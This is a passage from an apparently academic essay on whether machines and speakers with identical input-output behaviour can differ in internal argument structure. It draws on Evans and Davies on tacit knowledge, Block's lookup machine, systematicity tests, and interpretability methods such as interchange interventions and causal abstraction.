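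Doherty, in *Computational Individuation*, objects that purely structural accounts can't distinguish 0 from 1. In a system with NOT, AND and OR, swapping the two digits throughout leaves NOT unchanged and exchanges AND with OR, because "not both" is equivalent to "not the one or not the other". The overall pattern is preserved, so if a digit is only its position in the pattern, 0 and 1 are the same digit, which is absurd. The proof requires both AND and OR, since a system with only one of them lacks this symmetry. Doherty grants this but maintains that a single symmetrical system is enough to refute the view. The objection doesn't apply to Dewhurst, because his digits are physically different voltages, though Doherty adds that Dewhurst then can't treat different kinds of hardware as equivalent.

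Doherty doesn't apply the same reasoning to argument places. If we do, the result is not absurd, because an adder like the pan can work with one role, even though a binary machine can't work with one digit.

We again have to infer what mechanists should say about P and Q, and the answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. As whole machines, P and Q may use the same digits and the same units (an adding unit and a counter), and they have the same table of inputs and outputs, so they are equivalent by Fresco and Miłkowski's criteria. Inside the machines, the adding units receive different numbers. That might be a computational difference by the same criteria, because what matters is how a part relates to the system around it. Dewhurst relies on internal physical structure alone, so if Q is just the P box turned round, he should say that the two boxes are the same mechanism and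 that the difference lies in which gauge feeds which socket.

### Biological function

Some philosophers look beyond the device but appeal to its biological function rather than to representation. Its biological function is roughly the effect that led natural selection to preserve it. Shagrir notes in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that some of these philosophers take the wider environment into account, because the whole system, including sensors and muscles, can be as indeterminate as a single gate.

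Suppose a nerve cell receives signals from two touch-sensitive hairs and behaves like the first gate in the device with three ranges. In one species, any response above the lowest makes the animal freeze, and the cell persisted because freezing at a slight touch hides the animal. On this view, the cell computes OR. In another species, only the highest response has an effect, and the cell persisted because that response makes the animal leap away when something presses hard on both sides. On this view, that cell computes AND, even if it is physically identical to the first. The view may be closer to the semantic view than it looks, since one family of theories explains representation in terms of biological function.

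Defenders of this view do not raise the case of P and Q, but extending the view to them makes the answer depend on history. Suppose that an animal's brain multiplies fruit per tree by number of trees. If selection favoured the circuit only for its final product, the circuit's function is to multiply, and which number serves as the counter is a detail of how it works. But suppose that the animal often stops partway and acts on the running total, taking it to be the amount of fruit in the trees considered so far. P's totals would then be right and Q's would be misleading, as with the bottles and crates. Such an animal has a use for the counter as well as for the product.

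### Mathematical content and the gloss

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan gives content a place in computational theories, but only mathematical content. A device's inputs represent the arguments of a function, and its outputs represent the values. In one of her examples, a theory of how people reach for things, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. In one dimension, if the hand is at 10 cm and the target is at 30 cm, the result is 20 cm. A sailor who knew where his ship and some buried treasure were relative to port could use the same subtraction to plot a course.

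Egan assigns contents such as "hand" and "target", which she calls cognitive, to a gloss that connects the theory with the ability it explains. She imagines identical visual mechanisms on two planets. On Earth the mechanism's states vary with the edges of objects, and on the other planet, where light behaves differently, they vary with shadows. We would say the states represent edges on Earth and shadows on the other planet, but the computation is the same.

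Since subtraction isn't commutative, the mathematical description specifies which vector is subtracted from which. Swapping them in the reaching example gives −20 cm, which would send the hand the wrong way. Describing a machine as multiplying 3 and 5 doesn't distinguish the roles of the two numbers in this way. However, Egan includes algorithms in the theory proper, along with the function. Her view can therefore distinguish P from Q without mentioning bottles, although she doesn't consider such a pair. The theory includes the fact that 6 is two threes, and the gloss adds that it is the contents of two crates. Her view therefore depends on when two algorithms count as the same, which is difficult to settle.

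### The arm with two sensors

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that Egan can't keep other content out of the theory. He describes two ways to connect the same gate to two touch sensors and a mechanical arm. The gate's output is high if either input is high, and otherwise low. In the first arrangement, high voltages represent pressure on the left and right sides of the arm's grasping surface, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the second, low voltages represent pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed.

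Shagrir says that OR explains the movement in the first arrangement and AND explains it in the second. The gate is the same in both, so something outside it must determine which function explains the movement. He proposes that the deciding factor is what the voltages represent. If Egan replied that the theory doesn't distinguish OR from AND, mathematical content would be as much a gloss as content about edges.

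In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the gate's response to each voltage is an internal causal fact. The relevant external facts are causal too, because they concern how voltages at the sensors affect what the device does. We may describe those facts by saying that a voltage represents pressure, but that description doesn't explain the movement. She says that once we have specified what the gate does under each input voltage, its computational description is fully determinate.

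Egan is right that we can predict every movement of the arm from the wiring without using the word "represents", but this doesn't quite remove Shagrir's problem. A complete specification of the gate's voltages fits OR and AND equally well, so if one of them is the right description in each arrangement, the connections to the sensors and the arm must be part of what makes it right. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about whether those connections amount to content.

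Their example can also test argument order, though neither of them uses it for that. If the wires from the two sensors are crossed, the arm still moves on the same occasions, in either arrangement, but the first input now carries information about the right side instead of the left. On Shagrir's view, the content of that input has changed while the function and the movements have stayed the same. On Egan's view, the change belongs to the gloss. Neither view gives the gate itself a first and a second role, because swapping the gate's inputs never changes its output.

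### How much do matching outputs fix?

Whether two devices are input-output equivalent depends on whether we compare their voltages or what the voltages stand for. Two devices can produce the same output voltages for the same input voltages and still compute different functions, as the gate does in the two arms. Devices that differ in their voltages can also compute the same function. For example, the 5-volt device and its mirror image are both AND gates if 5 V means true in one and false in the other.

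Still, the physical table rules out at least fourteen of the sixteen functions when there are two voltages and all the wires share one labelling. For the four gates that are their own duals, it rules out all but one. Curtis-Trudel argues in *The Determinacy of Computation* (2022) that a physical system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme. That seems right for the function, provided that the scheme also fixes how to group the voltages, but it doesn't follow that the identity includes argument places.

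If we compare systems by what their inputs and outputs stand for, equivalent systems compute the same function by definition. But if the function is commutative, this doesn't determine the argument structure. We could know that a machine multiplies, and what every voltage on its sockets stands for, without being able to tell which number it uses as the counter or whether it has a counter at all.

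## What would make an internal argument structure real rather than a way of describing behaviour?

Someone who says that a multiplying machine has a counter might be describing a part of the machine, or might only be organising its answers in a convenient way, as a librarian can shelve the same books by author or by subject. Philosophers of language have argued about a similar question since around 1970, mostly using speakers and grammars as examples.

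### Two grammars for the same sentences

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two systems of rules for English that yield exactly the same infinite set of sentences. One is an old-fashioned system based on Latin grammar, and the other is a leaner one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style rules, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike.

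For Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour correctly, but it guides behaviour only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it. He imagined a group of boys learning English, half from one grammar and half from another that is equivalent to it. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the half who learned it. Neither guides native speakers, who mostly can't state any rules. Noam Chomsky and his followers still held that one of two equivalent grammars could be the right one, because native speakers have it implicitly in mind. Quine was willing to believe this if someone could explain what would count as evidence for it.

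Quine gives the example of a sentence ABC, which one grammar divides into AB and C and another into A and BC. In "cats chase dogs", the first grammar would group "cats chase" and the second "chase dogs". Asking speakers which division is right doesn't help, because linguists don't yet know what the question means. Quine thinks the claim that one division is right has to connect with something speakers are disposed to do besides recognising grammatical sentences, such as accepting some transformations or inferences and not others.

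Even that may not be enough. In "Cats chase dogs and eat mice", "chase dogs" functions as a unit, while in "Cats chase, and foxes avoid, dogs", "cats chase" does. English speakers accept both sentences, though the second is rather stiff.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans replied to this kind of challenge in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa", for instance, means that John is bald. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) explains and criticises the example.

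One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 21. Ten of these specify what each name stands for, ten specify what each predicate is true of, and the last explains how to combine a name with a predicate. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so we can't choose between them by asking speakers what the sentences mean.

Evans proposed that the axioms describe states that cause a speaker's reactions. If the list of 100 axioms is right, the speaker has a separate state for each sentence, whereas on the word-by-word theory she has twenty states, one for each word. Two of these states help to explain her reaction to any sentence, and each state is involved in her reactions to ten sentences.

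Suppose an illness makes a speaker with twenty states forget "a", so that she loses all ten sentences containing it at once. A friend then tells her that "Fa" means that John is bald. She still understands "F", so she can work out that "a" stands for John and recover the other nine sentences. A speaker with 100 separate states would recover only "Fa", and there would be no obvious reason for an illness to have removed just those ten sentences in the first place.

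If the speaker with twenty states forgets both "a" and "F", she loses 19 sentences rather than 20, because "Fa" contains both words. A lesson on "Ga" restores the nine that contain "a" but not "F". "Fa" comes back only after she relearns "F", perhaps from "Fb".

The blog essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a harder comparison that Martin Davies took up in 1987. In a third theory, each predicate's axiom includes its own instructions for combining with a name, so the theory needs no separate axiom for combining words and has only twenty axioms. It predicts the same results as the 21-axiom theory when a speaker learns or loses a word.

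Davies's proposal was to look at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose people start using these sentences to describe yesterday instead of today, and a speaker discovers this from a sentence containing "F". If she has one rule for combining words, changing it affects all 100 sentences. If each predicate has its own copy of the rule, changing the copy for "F" affects only ten. (This assumes that she doesn't put the change down to the meaning of "F" itself.)

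| Event | 100 axioms | 20 axioms | 21 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lessons cover every word once | She understands 10 sentences | She understands 100 | She understands 100 |
| She forgets "a", then has one lesson on "Fa" | She recovers 1 | She recovers 10 | She recovers 10 |
| One sentence with "F" shows her that the combining rule has changed | She revises 1 | She revises 10 | She revises 100 |

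### A list that breaks like a grammar

Davies also showed that patterns of loss can mislead us about a speaker's internal structure. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of all 100 sentences in a ten-by-ten grid. Two kinds of nutrient feed the cells, and when a supply fails, she loses a whole row or column. She seems to have lost a name or a predicate, although she has only a list of sentence meanings. Davies thought the problem was that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells, and he appealed to revision partly to exclude such cases.

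The essay questions whether revision is safe from a similar trick, and it's possible to construct one. Suppose the grid has a clerk. When the speaker learns that "a" now stands for Fred, the clerk rewrites all ten cells in the row for "a", so the speaker's revisions match those of someone with a separate state for "a". But to write the correct entries, the clerk has to combine the new information about "a" with what each predicate contributes. The structure is real, but it belongs to the process that updates the grid, and the speaker still consults only one cell when she later hears "Ga".

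Evidence about how a network learned wouldn't show that it uses a common state for a word when it answers. Its training could make use of the word's occurrence in many sentences and still produce a network that responds to each sentence separately.

### Are these states about meaning?

Evans didn't think his states were beliefs, because a belief can be used in many ways. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous might avoid it, warn her family or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The state corresponding to "a" only helps a speaker understand and produce sentences containing "a". Philosophers call this kind of state tacit knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, they introduced the term because speakers can rarely state this knowledge, which is largely inaccessible to consciousness.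 So a speaker who has never heard of the 21 axioms might still have states corresponding to them.

Wright accepts that data on learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doubts that they favour the word-by-word theory. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a causal claim that doesn't mention what "a" stands for, for example that a single brain state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a".

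Wright also asks why Evans has 20 states for 21 axioms, with no state for the axiom that combines words. On Evans's account, someone who knows how to interpret each name with any predicate, and each predicate with any name, already knows how to interpret the combinations. The combining axiom therefore describes no further knowledge, though the theory would be useless without it. This is a problem for anyone interested in argument structure, because that axiom relates a name to a predicate's open place. Evans's original evidence supports separate states for the words, but Davies's evidence from revision is more relevant to how the words fit together.

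Another complaint is that Evans's account is circular. He explains knowing a name in terms of what the speaker does with predicates she knows, and knowing a predicate in terms of names. Wright concedes that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words, but he wants a better account of what the dispositions are.

Wright's alternative starts from homing pigeons. A theorist could write a program that takes information about an unfamiliar place and works out which way to fly home, and later research would show whether and how pigeons embody it. The program's parts needn't match brain states one to one. In his chapter *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Alexander Miller argues that this proposal presupposes Evans and Davies's account, including Davies's "mirror constraint", which requires a theory's structure to match the causal structure of the speaker's competence. Wright's proposal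 does seem to need some such match, since otherwise a pigeon would embody every program that works out the right direction home.

Wright's supplemented list includes a shared state for "a", so both sides can accept that the speaker has more structure than a bare list provides. They disagree about whether that state represents John. Evidence of a common cause can therefore support a claim about structure without settling what the state represents.

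Christopher Peacocke suggested in 1986 that some claims about structure belong at a "level 1.5", between Marr's top and middle levels. This level specifies the information that a system's algorithm draws on. One speaker might interpret the name first and another the predicate first, but both could draw on the information that "a" stands for John.

The idea also applies to P and Q, the machines that multiply by repeated addition. P's steps follow the equation x × (k + 1) = x × k + x, because each pass adds another x. Q's steps follow (k + 1) × y = k × y + y. Either equation, together with a starting total of zero, determines the whole multiplication table for positive numbers. If the machines draw on these equations, they differ at level 1.5. If the loops are wired in, it is less clear that the machines draw on any information about multiplication, and they may differ only in their algorithms.

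### Which words are the predicates?

The evidence from Evans's small language divides its words into two groups of ten but doesn't show which group contains the predicates. If we swapped the rows and columns of the ten-by-ten grid, the patterns of learning and loss would look the same.

Quine raises a related problem about the claim that every language has subjects and predicates. Linguists might find them in each language only because they have translated it into English. He argues that linguists need "an unequivocal behavioral criterion of subject and predicate" to test the claim.

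Quine had also argued in 1960 that how people use a predicate such as "rabbit" doesn't settle which things it applies to. As Williams (2007) explains in *Gavagai again*, Quine claimed that we could interpret it as applying to rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits or to parts still attached to rabbits, without much effect on which sentences count as true. Williams names Evans's *Identity and Predication* (1975) as a leading source of proposed counterexamples.

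The way words combine suggests how a counterexample could work. If "rabbit" meant an attached rabbit part and "white" had its usual meaning, "there is a white rabbit" would be true when a brown rabbit has a white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part. Speakers reject the sentence in that situation. An interpreter can account for this by making "white" mean "part of a white animal", but then "white foot" no longer applies to the foot. The interpreter could give "white" different meanings in the two phrases, but would then have to treat it as a coincidence that speakers use the same word in both.

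Combinations can also help to separate names from predicates, because "not" interacts differently with joined names and joined predicates. Suppose the small language now includes "and" and "not", and that John is bald but Harry isn't. "John and Harry are both not bald" is false, while "it is not the case that John and Harry are both bald" is true, so it matters whether "not" applies to the predicate or to the whole sentence. It doesn't matter when two predicates are joined, since "John is not bald-and-happy" means the same as "it is not the case that John is bald and happy".

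This asymmetry still doesn't determine every feature of a logician's notation. The usual notation treats "is bald" as an operation and John as its argument. Another treats "John" as an operation that takes a predicate and returns "true" if the predicate applies to him. Both preserve the difference between the two kinds of word. Which word counts as the operation may be only a matter of notation, like the choice between "on top of" and "underneath".

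### A machine that looks up its conversation

A list can easily store a hundred sentences, and *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that uses a list to hold a whole conversation. Programmers work out every conversation that someone could type within an hour, and record those in which the machine's side is sensible. When a human judge types the first sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark from the judge, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

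In another version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, with one sensible reply after each possible remark. If the judge could choose from only a thousand sentences at each turn, ten turns would produce 10<sup>30</sup> branches. But the number is finite, and Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible. He thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers.

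Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, so two systems could give the same responses to every possible input and still differ in intelligence. He allows that Martians with psychological mechanisms very different from ours could be intelligent, because he objects only to machines that look up stored responses.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The example is useful here whether or not that is right. Suppose the judge writes that the cats chased the dogs and then asks who ran away. The machine replies "the dogs". Later it also correctly answers a question about which animals were chasing. The recorded conversation contains both replies, but the machine has no state that records that the cats are the chasers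 and is used to produce both. If someone changed the later reply in the recording, the earlier one would stay the same.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Almost anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this pattern in human abilities systematicity, and argued that a list of the sentences a person understands wouldn't explain it. They explained it by supposing that mental representations have parts. On their account, the part for John contributes about the same thing in both sentences, and mental operations depend on where each part goes.

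Their argument goes beyond Evans's example, in which a name occupies only one kind of place, because it requires the same item to work in two roles. This gives us a reason to expect a system to represent John separately from his role, and also to record which role he has. The argument doesn't show how the roles are ordered, because a mind that recorded the one loved before the lover would understand both sentences just as well.

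Block's machine could also behave systematically if its programmers were careful. But its mechanism wouldn't explain this, since the programmers could have left out every conversation about Mary loving John without affecting those about John loving Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is best taken as an inference to an explanation, and it is stronger for a system that learned from a limited sample than for one whose designers anticipated every question.

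Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, complain that machine learning researchers often cite this argument about representations and then test only behaviour. Their survey grades the tests using three levels that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994:

- A weakly systematic system can handle familiar words in new combinations, provided that each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position.
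- A quasi-systematic system can also do this with clauses inside other clauses.
- A strongly systematic system can handle a word in a position where it never occurred during training.

Many existing tests are easier to pass than they appear. In SCAN, for example, a network has to turn commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. One version chooses the training examples at random from the 20,910 commands. Vegner and colleagues suspect that it tests only weak systematicity, because even with 98 per cent of the commands held back, test commands without an "and" appear in the training set about eight times each on average. Another version trains the network on a word only on its own, then tests it on combinations containing that word. This version is meant to test strong systematicity, but Vegner and colleagues cite an argument that simple modelling tricks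 are enough for good performance on SCAN.

COGS, which asks a network to convert sentences into logical formulas, is more demanding. Its cases include nouns that switch between subject and object, and the survey counts all of them as tests of strong systematicity. But failure on COGS is hard to interpret. ReCOGS, a revised version, changes the format of the formulas but not their meaning, and the same kinds of network do much better on its sentences with new structures, so their earlier failures may have had more to do with the format than with the roles. The survey recommends SLOG, which adopts those corrections and adds 17 kinds of test.

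Most of the image tests in the survey require only weak systematicity, or don't control their examples well enough for anyone to tell whether they require more. With large pretrained models, researchers usually don't know which positions a word occupied in the training data, so a test that seems to require strong systematicity may require only the weak kind.

Vegner and colleagues find mixed evidence about the internal structure of networks. They describe an experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on tasks that recombined a few hidden variables. The researchers could decode the variables from the network's activations, but the network didn't use them on new kinds of task and failed at them. So a behavioural failure doesn't show that the network lacks the relevant information.

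### Is this only more behaviour?

Quine asked for a connection with observable dispositions, and in a sense Evans supplied one, because what a speaker says after a lesson or an illness is behaviour. A critic could therefore object that Evans has only considered behaviour in a wider range of circumstances and hasn't found anything beneath it.

The objection is right about lessons, because a lesson reaches a speaker through the same channel as an ordinary question. Block's programmers could include conversations in which the judge announces that "a" now stands for Fred, along with suitable replies to everything the judge might say next. Within the hour, the machine would appear to revise ten sentences at once. Systems with the same input-output behaviour over long enough conversations also respond alike to lessons, so these responses can't distinguish the machine from a speaker with a state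 for "a".

Damage differs from an input because we can't describe a damage test without mentioning the system's parts. Someone can still count the effects of damage as "behaviour", but "behaviour" then includes facts about the system's internals, so the claim that behaviour fixes structure no longer conflicts with Evans.

The evidence for a state is also different from the state itself. Evans thought that a satisfactory theory of the brain would settle which axioms describe a speaker. Wright replies that data on learning and loss would determine which theory of the brain to accept. Even if Wright is correct about the order of discovery, a speaker who never forgets or relearns a word could still have a single state that helps to cause her reactions to each of ten sentences.

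### One source for every use

A causal criterion survives these objections. A system treats an item as filling a role if a single state encodes the item in that role, and every step that depends on the item having that role gets this information from that state. Replacing the state with the one for another item in the same role should change all of those steps to fit the new item, without affecting the items in other roles.

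P meets this criterion because a single counter setting determines whether it makes each further pass, and changing that setting doesn't affect the number that P adds. The pebble adder fails because its pan has only one role, so it has no separate states for a first and a second number. Block's machine also fails, because each reply comes from its own entry in the recording.

The criterion also rules out Davies's nutrient supply, which feeds all ten cells in a row. Changing the supply can affect whether the cells live or starve, but it can't make all ten sentences be about Fred instead of John. A common cause is not enough unless its different states correspond to different items.

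The source can be a pattern spread over thousands of units, as long as changing the pattern has the right effects. "Every use" needs a stated range, because a person might have one state for "a" when she listens and another when she speaks. After an injury, she could then lose the name in one activity and keep it in the other. Each state would be the common source for its own range of uses.

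## How can an intervention tell apart two systems that answer alike?

Evans and Davies had to argue from how speakers learn words, lose them through illness and revise their understanding of them, because nobody can swap a speaker's internal state for one name with her state for another. Researchers can make this kind of swap in a neural network, because they can read and overwrite every number inside it. They can replace the state that seems to represent an item in a role and check whether the later steps change to fit the new item.

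### A value borrowed from another run

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the system on one input, the source, and records the state of one part. Then she runs the system on another input, the base, overwrites the same part with the recorded state, lets the run continue, and reads the output.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that it computes a subtotal S = x + y and then adds z. For the base input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9, and using that value in the base run changes the algorithm's result to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher chooses a place in the network that might hold S, replaces its state in the base run with its state from the source run, and checks whether the network also returns 12.

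A match on this pair alone would prove little. A network that adds the last two numbers first has a source subtotal of 11, so it would also return 1 + 11 = 12. The outputs agree because each source number is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the original hypothesis still predicts 12, but a network that adds the last two numbers first would return 15. So the method requires a match on every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers usually sample pairs and report the interchange accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching interventions.

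Even a perfect score would not show how the network computed the sum of x and y. The intervention replaces S as a whole, so it doesn't show whether x and y had different roles in producing S.

### The test on P and Q

Replacing the counter separates P and Q, even though their ordinary outputs never differ. Both return 15 for (3, 5), but P uses the second number as the counter and Q uses the first. The intervention replaces the counter in each system's base run on (3, 5) with the counter from its source run on (4, 2). P's counter becomes 2, so P adds 3 twice and returns 6. Q's counter becomes 4, so Q adds 5 four times and returns 20.

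A researcher could easily choose a test that fails to distinguish P from Q, by instead replacing the second input wherever each machine stores it. In P, this replaces the counter, so P returns 3 × 2 = 6. In Q, it replaces the number added, so Q adds 2 three times and also returns 6. The replacement puts each machine in the state it would have had on the ordinary input (3, 2), and P and Q agree on all ordinary inputs.

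The counter swap doesn't create a new kind of state either. It leaves P as if it had received (3, 2) and Q as if it had received (4, 5), so we could have obtained 6 and 20 by giving the machines those inputs. The swap told them apart only because we knew which state was the counter. The researcher therefore has to identify the counter by what it does. If she changes the stored 5 to 2 and watches the running total, P still adds 3 on each pass but makes two passes instead of five, while Q still makes three passes but adds 2 on each.

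She can also make the swap partway through a run, which can produce a combination of states that no input produces. Suppose she lets each system make two passes on (3, 5), then changes the state that carries the second input from 5 to 2. P has already made two passes, so it stops at 6. Q holds 10 and has one pass left, in which it adds 2 and reaches 12. She could instead replace the running total with its value after two passes on (4, 2), which is 8 in P and 4 in Q. P then adds 3 three more times and returns 17, while Q adds 5 once and returns 9.

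| Change to the run on (3, 5), with values from (4, 2) | P returns | Q returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| Replace the counter before the first pass | 6 | 20 |
| Replace the state carrying the second input before the first pass | 6 | 6 |
| Replace the state carrying the second input after two passes | 6 | 12 |
| Replace the running total after two passes | 17 | 9 |

For the last two tests, she needs to know what stage each machine has reached, but she doesn't need to know in advance which number is the counter.

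None of these tests applies to the pebble adder, which has no separate state for either number.

### When does a network implement an algorithm?

In the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. The theory treats both as causal models, which consist of variables and a mechanism that sets each variable's value from the others. In the simplest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of the network's variables, and some of the network's variables may belong to no group. A translation rule turns the state of each group into a value of the corresponding variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

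Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that a constructive abstraction breaks down into three kinds of simplification: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. To describe P as having a counter, a number added and a total, we ignore the clock that times the passes, treat a bundle of wires as one counter, and read all voltages above some threshold as a 1. They also extend the theory to variables that share neurons. Because real matches are seldom perfect, they use interchange accuracy to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

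The 2021 paper applied the method to natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases, such as the two objects, and combines the results step by step up a tree. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, scored about 88 per cent on a hard set of problems, and an older type of network scored about 46 per cent. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly realised the tree and the older one did not. This is good evidence that the method can detect structure, but the two networks didn't answer alike, so the result doesn't bear on pairs like P and Q.

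For such pairs, the result depends heavily on how we write the algorithm. Let H be the hypothesis that the counter takes the value of the second input and that the output is the first input times the counter. If both inputs range from 1 to 9, there are 81 possible combinations of inputs and 6,561 pairs of a base and a source. H is right for all 6,561 pairs on P's counter but for only 209 on Q's, or about 3 per cent, which are the pairs where the ratio of the two inputs is the same in the base as in the source.

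That isn't decisive, because H also scores 100 per cent on Q if we assign H's "counter" to the part of Q that carries the number added. H goes straight from two factors to a product, so only its name makes the variable a counter. A hypothesis about roles has to include something that the roles affect differently, such as the running total after each pass.

### Variables spread over many neurons

P and Q keep their numbers in separate registers, but a network may spread one number over many neurons and use each neuron for several numbers. Suppose a network version of P has two neurons, one holding the number added plus the counter and the other holding the number added minus the counter. On (3, 5) they hold 8 and −2, and on (4, 2) they hold 6 and 2. If we run the network on (3, 5) but give the first neuron its value from (4, 2), the network returns 2 × 4 = 8. If we replace the second neuron's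 value instead, it returns 5 × 3 = 15. Neither result is the 6 we would get by replacing P's counter in the same way.

We can recover the counter by changing coordinates. Half the sum of the two neurons is the number added, and half their difference is the counter. In these coordinates the base is (3, 5) and the source is (4, 2), so replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (3, 2). Converting back to neuron values sets the neurons to 5 and 1, and the network returns 6. The rule for changing coordinates is called an alignment map. It must be invertible so that we can put the altered state back into the network.

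Researchers seldom know the right map in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe in detail, learns one as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that each variable of the algorithm may occupy.
2. Take a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm returns if the variable has its source value in the base run.
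3. Apply the current map to the network's states for both inputs, replace the variable's coordinates, translate back and finish the run.
4. Adjust the map by gradient descent to make the algorithm's output more probable, and repeat for many pairs.
5. Measure interchange accuracy on pairs that the search did not use.

The original version of the search allowed only rotations, possibly with a reflection. The change of coordinates in the two-neuron network is of this kind, apart from its scale.

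The search adjusts the map solely to get the right final outputs. So if we ran it on a network version of Q with hypothesis H, it could repeat the mistake of tracing inputs by settling on the number added and reporting a perfect match for a "counter" that takes the second input.

### How many accounts can fit one network?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the standard tests single out one explanation of a network. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The network was small enough for them to search its parts exhaustively.

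One search found 85 circuits that still computed XOR when everything else was removed. When each neuron in a circuit was read as a logic gate, each circuit had an average of about 536 readings consistent with its activations, or 45,543 in all. Another search began with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. Both algorithms had perfect interchange accuracy, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

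As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in those that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

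Some of these explanations can be true together, even though the same algorithm in two different places was counted as two incompatible explanations. A network can hold one value in two places. If P copied its counter into a second register before using it, replacing either copy early enough would have the same effect, and both descriptions would be true.

Others do conflict. In one published example, two readings of the same circuit differ in which neuron fills which place. On one reading, the first neuron computes "not both", the second computes "neither", and a later neuron computes "if the first, then the second". On the other, the first computes "neither", the second computes "not both", and the later neuron computes "if the second, then the first". Both readings give the same formula, but they swap which neuron is the antecedent and which is the consequent.

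Both readings fit because each of the two neurons has a different activation for zero, one and two true inputs, so we can put the boundary between true and false in either gap, as with Shagrir's three voltage ranges. This search only required a reading to fit the activations that ordinary inputs produce, but an interchange intervention would separate the two readings. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, we would replace the first neuron's state in the base run with its state in the source run. The output step negates the conditional, so the network should answer "false" on the first reading and "true" on the second, which means that at least one reading is wrong about the network.

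### One network with two accounts, or two networks?

The XOR results concern rival explanations of a single network, so they don't show that two networks with the same outputs work differently. They also make such a difference harder to establish. If a researcher fits one algorithm to the first network and a different one to the second, each algorithm may also fit the other network. She has to test both algorithms on both networks.

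In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare two networks without specifying the algorithm either one uses. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then test whether a network's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. They measure resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one set of vectors into the other. If the vectors can't be used to tell which network a variant came from, the two networks count as sharing an algorithm.

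They tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the six methods sort the numbers first, and two rely on counting. They built 100 networks for each method, all at least 96 per cent accurate. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, networks using the same method scored high, networks using different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged 0.01. So the measure can separate networks that answer almost alike, and it gives some indication of how much their methods differ.

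A test of linear resemblance would have trouble separating P and Q. After two passes on inputs x and y, P's total, number added and counter are 2x, x and y, while Q's are 2y, y and x. A fixed linear transformation turns either list into the other, so the test can't separate the machines while both are still running. It would have to include a stage at which one machine has finished on some of the inputs. After four passes on (3, 5), for example, Q has finished with 15 and P is still at 12.

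### A map that does the work itself

The search for an alignment becomes much easier to satisfy if the map can be as complicated as we like. In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always leave different states in every layer.
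- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

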